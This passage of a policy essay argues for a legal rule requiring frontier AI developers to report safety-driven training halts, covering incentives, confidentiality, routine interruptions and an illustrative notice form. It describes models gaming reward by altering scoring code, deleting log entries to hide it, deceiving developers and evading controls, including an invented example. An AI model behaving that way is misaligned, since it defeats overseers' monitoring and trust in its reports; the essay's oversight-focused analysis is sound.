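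The nuclear rule largely avoids this, because an operator who keeps running a reactor past its limits violates its license. Without such limits for AI, a law could require a report when a developer finds the evidence, rather than when it decides to stop. Both developers would then have to report what their models had done and whether they had stopped. Filing might even make the more careful developer look better.

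If a company that finds evidence must file a notice, it has a reason to look less hard. Legislators would therefore need to require a minimum amount of testing during training, which is one argument for Amodei's proposals on assessment and mandatory testing. They would also have to decide how courts could use a notice. Companies would be more willing to file under a rule that a notice is not in itself an admission of fault. Amodei wants existing liability left intact, and such a narrow rule could be compatible with that, as long as injured people could still use the underlying facts.

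A report could also help a competitor, since a rival that learns of a two-month halt may hurry to take the lead. But secrecy also encourages speed, because each developer assumes that the others are still racing. Reporting confidentially to an agency reduces the first problem, and the agency could tell other developers about the danger without naming the company or saying how long it expects the delay to last. With so few companies at the frontier, they might guess anyway.

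On balance, the incentive objection is a strong argument against a rule that covers only pauses, but a much weaker one against a rule that treats companies the same whether they stop or continue.

### Trade secrets and security flaws

A company has legitimate reasons to keep some details of a halt confidential, such as the flaw a model exploited or the computing power it had used, but it can protect them without withholding the whole notice. The public could learn the date of the halt and the general type of danger, while officials received the details in confidence and published them once the company had fixed the flaw. Anthropic's June framework has a sensible rule for public documents, which is that a company removes only what it needs to protect and describes in general terms what it removed. The framework would also have an outside evaluator comment on whether the redactions in the company's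 risk report were appropriate.

Companies can also exaggerate how much secrecy they need. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer view of its position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. A company that can publish its pretraining progress can probably also disclose the date a run stopped.

Even the fact that a company has halted training can be sensitive. If a company announces that it halted a model because of the model's hacking ability, thieves learn where to find such a model. In cases like this, the agency should be able to delay publication for a fixed period, and should have to justify any renewal.

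### Routine stops and empty reasons

Large training runs often stop. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining its largest model, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, mostly because of hardware problems. Training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of California's threshold.

A rule that covered only stops above a minimum length would leave out most of these, but length alone isn't enough. A fire in a data center could stop a run for a month, while a company might need only two days to deal with a serious escape attempt. The notice requirement therefore has to depend partly on the reason for the stop, which the company knows better than anyone else. Legislators can make it harder to mislabel stops by covering those made wholly or partly for safety. They can also require the company to keep a log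 of longer stops that an auditor or embedded evaluator could check.

Reinforcement learning makes this line harder to draw. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that returns the expected answers to a test. Engineers treat this as an ordinary defect and may stop a run to fix the scoring program. A model that also edits the logs to hide what it did is more worrying. A workable rule would require developers to give notice when a model deceives them, evades their controls or reaches a system it isn't supposed to use, and would let engineers fix simpler cheating without giving notice.

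A company could comply with a rule requiring it to explain a halt in training and still give an uninformative reason. "We stopped to improve our safeguards," for example, would be true of almost every safety pause. The doubts Zvi Mowshowitz raises on his blog, thezvi, about compulsory risk assessments apply here too, though he supports independent audits of those assessments.

The nuclear reports suggest a partial answer, which is to ask for facts instead of a justification. It is harder to be vague about a date, the number of tests, what the model did in them and which safeguard failed. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements in required disclosures and require each developer to name an officer accountable for its safety framework. The same officer could sign the notice. These measures would not guarantee a frank account, but a company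 could be penalized if its notice contradicted its engineers' records. A developer that halts a run quickly may not understand the cause, and a legal requirement to explain it fully within three days would mostly produce guesses, so the form should also let a company answer "we don't know yet".

### An illustrative notice

The following rule and example are an illustration and don't come from any law or bill.

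An illustrative rule would require a large frontier developer to notify OES within 72 hours of obtaining credible evidence that a model has deceived it, evaded its controls or acquired a capability that the developer's safety framework treats as dangerous, whether or not it stops work. The developer would have the same deadline to report a decision to stop, postpone or cancel training, internal use or release, if it made that decision wholly or partly because of such evidence or because its safeguards are inadequate. The rule would cover unfinished models that the developer planned to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would not cover hardware failures, unstable learning, cost, ordinary scheduling, or an alarm that staff show to be false within 24 hours.

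An invented company might complete the form like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What stopped, and when | One reinforcement learning run, on 4 March 2027; customer products are unaffected |
| Progress | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP of a planned 2.0 × 10^26 |
| What happened | In 41 of 2,000 tasks, the model altered the program that scores its work; in six of these it also deleted the log entry |
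| Why this led to a stop | Monitoring depends on the logs, so staff can't rule out other hidden changes |
| Current use of the model | Isolated; 12 testers have access |
| Condition for resuming | No unlogged alteration in 10,000 further tasks |
| Who decided | The head of research, on the safety committee's advice |
| Withheld from the public version | How the model deleted the entries, until the company has fixed the flaw |
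| Next notice | Within 72 hours of resuming or cancelling, and otherwise after 90 days |

OES could publish the first row and the general type of danger after 30 days, and the rest when the flaw was fixed. Readers can check the condition for resuming. The model deleted log entries in 0.3% of the original tasks, so at the same rate it would do so in about 30 of 10,000 tasks. If it deleted none in 10,000 tasks, the true rate would probably be below 0.03%, at least on tasks of that kind. The result would be weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested.

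Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report withdrawing its long-horizon model from staff and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also have had to report the end of its September pause within three days instead of three weeks. Google would have had to report shelving Gemini 3.5 Pro only if safety had played a part.

Anthropic's postponed pretraining would count too, because the company decided that its safeguards weren't yet good enough. But a developer could avoid reporting a postponement by never setting a start date. To address this, the law could treat a run as planned once the developer has reserved the computing power for it.
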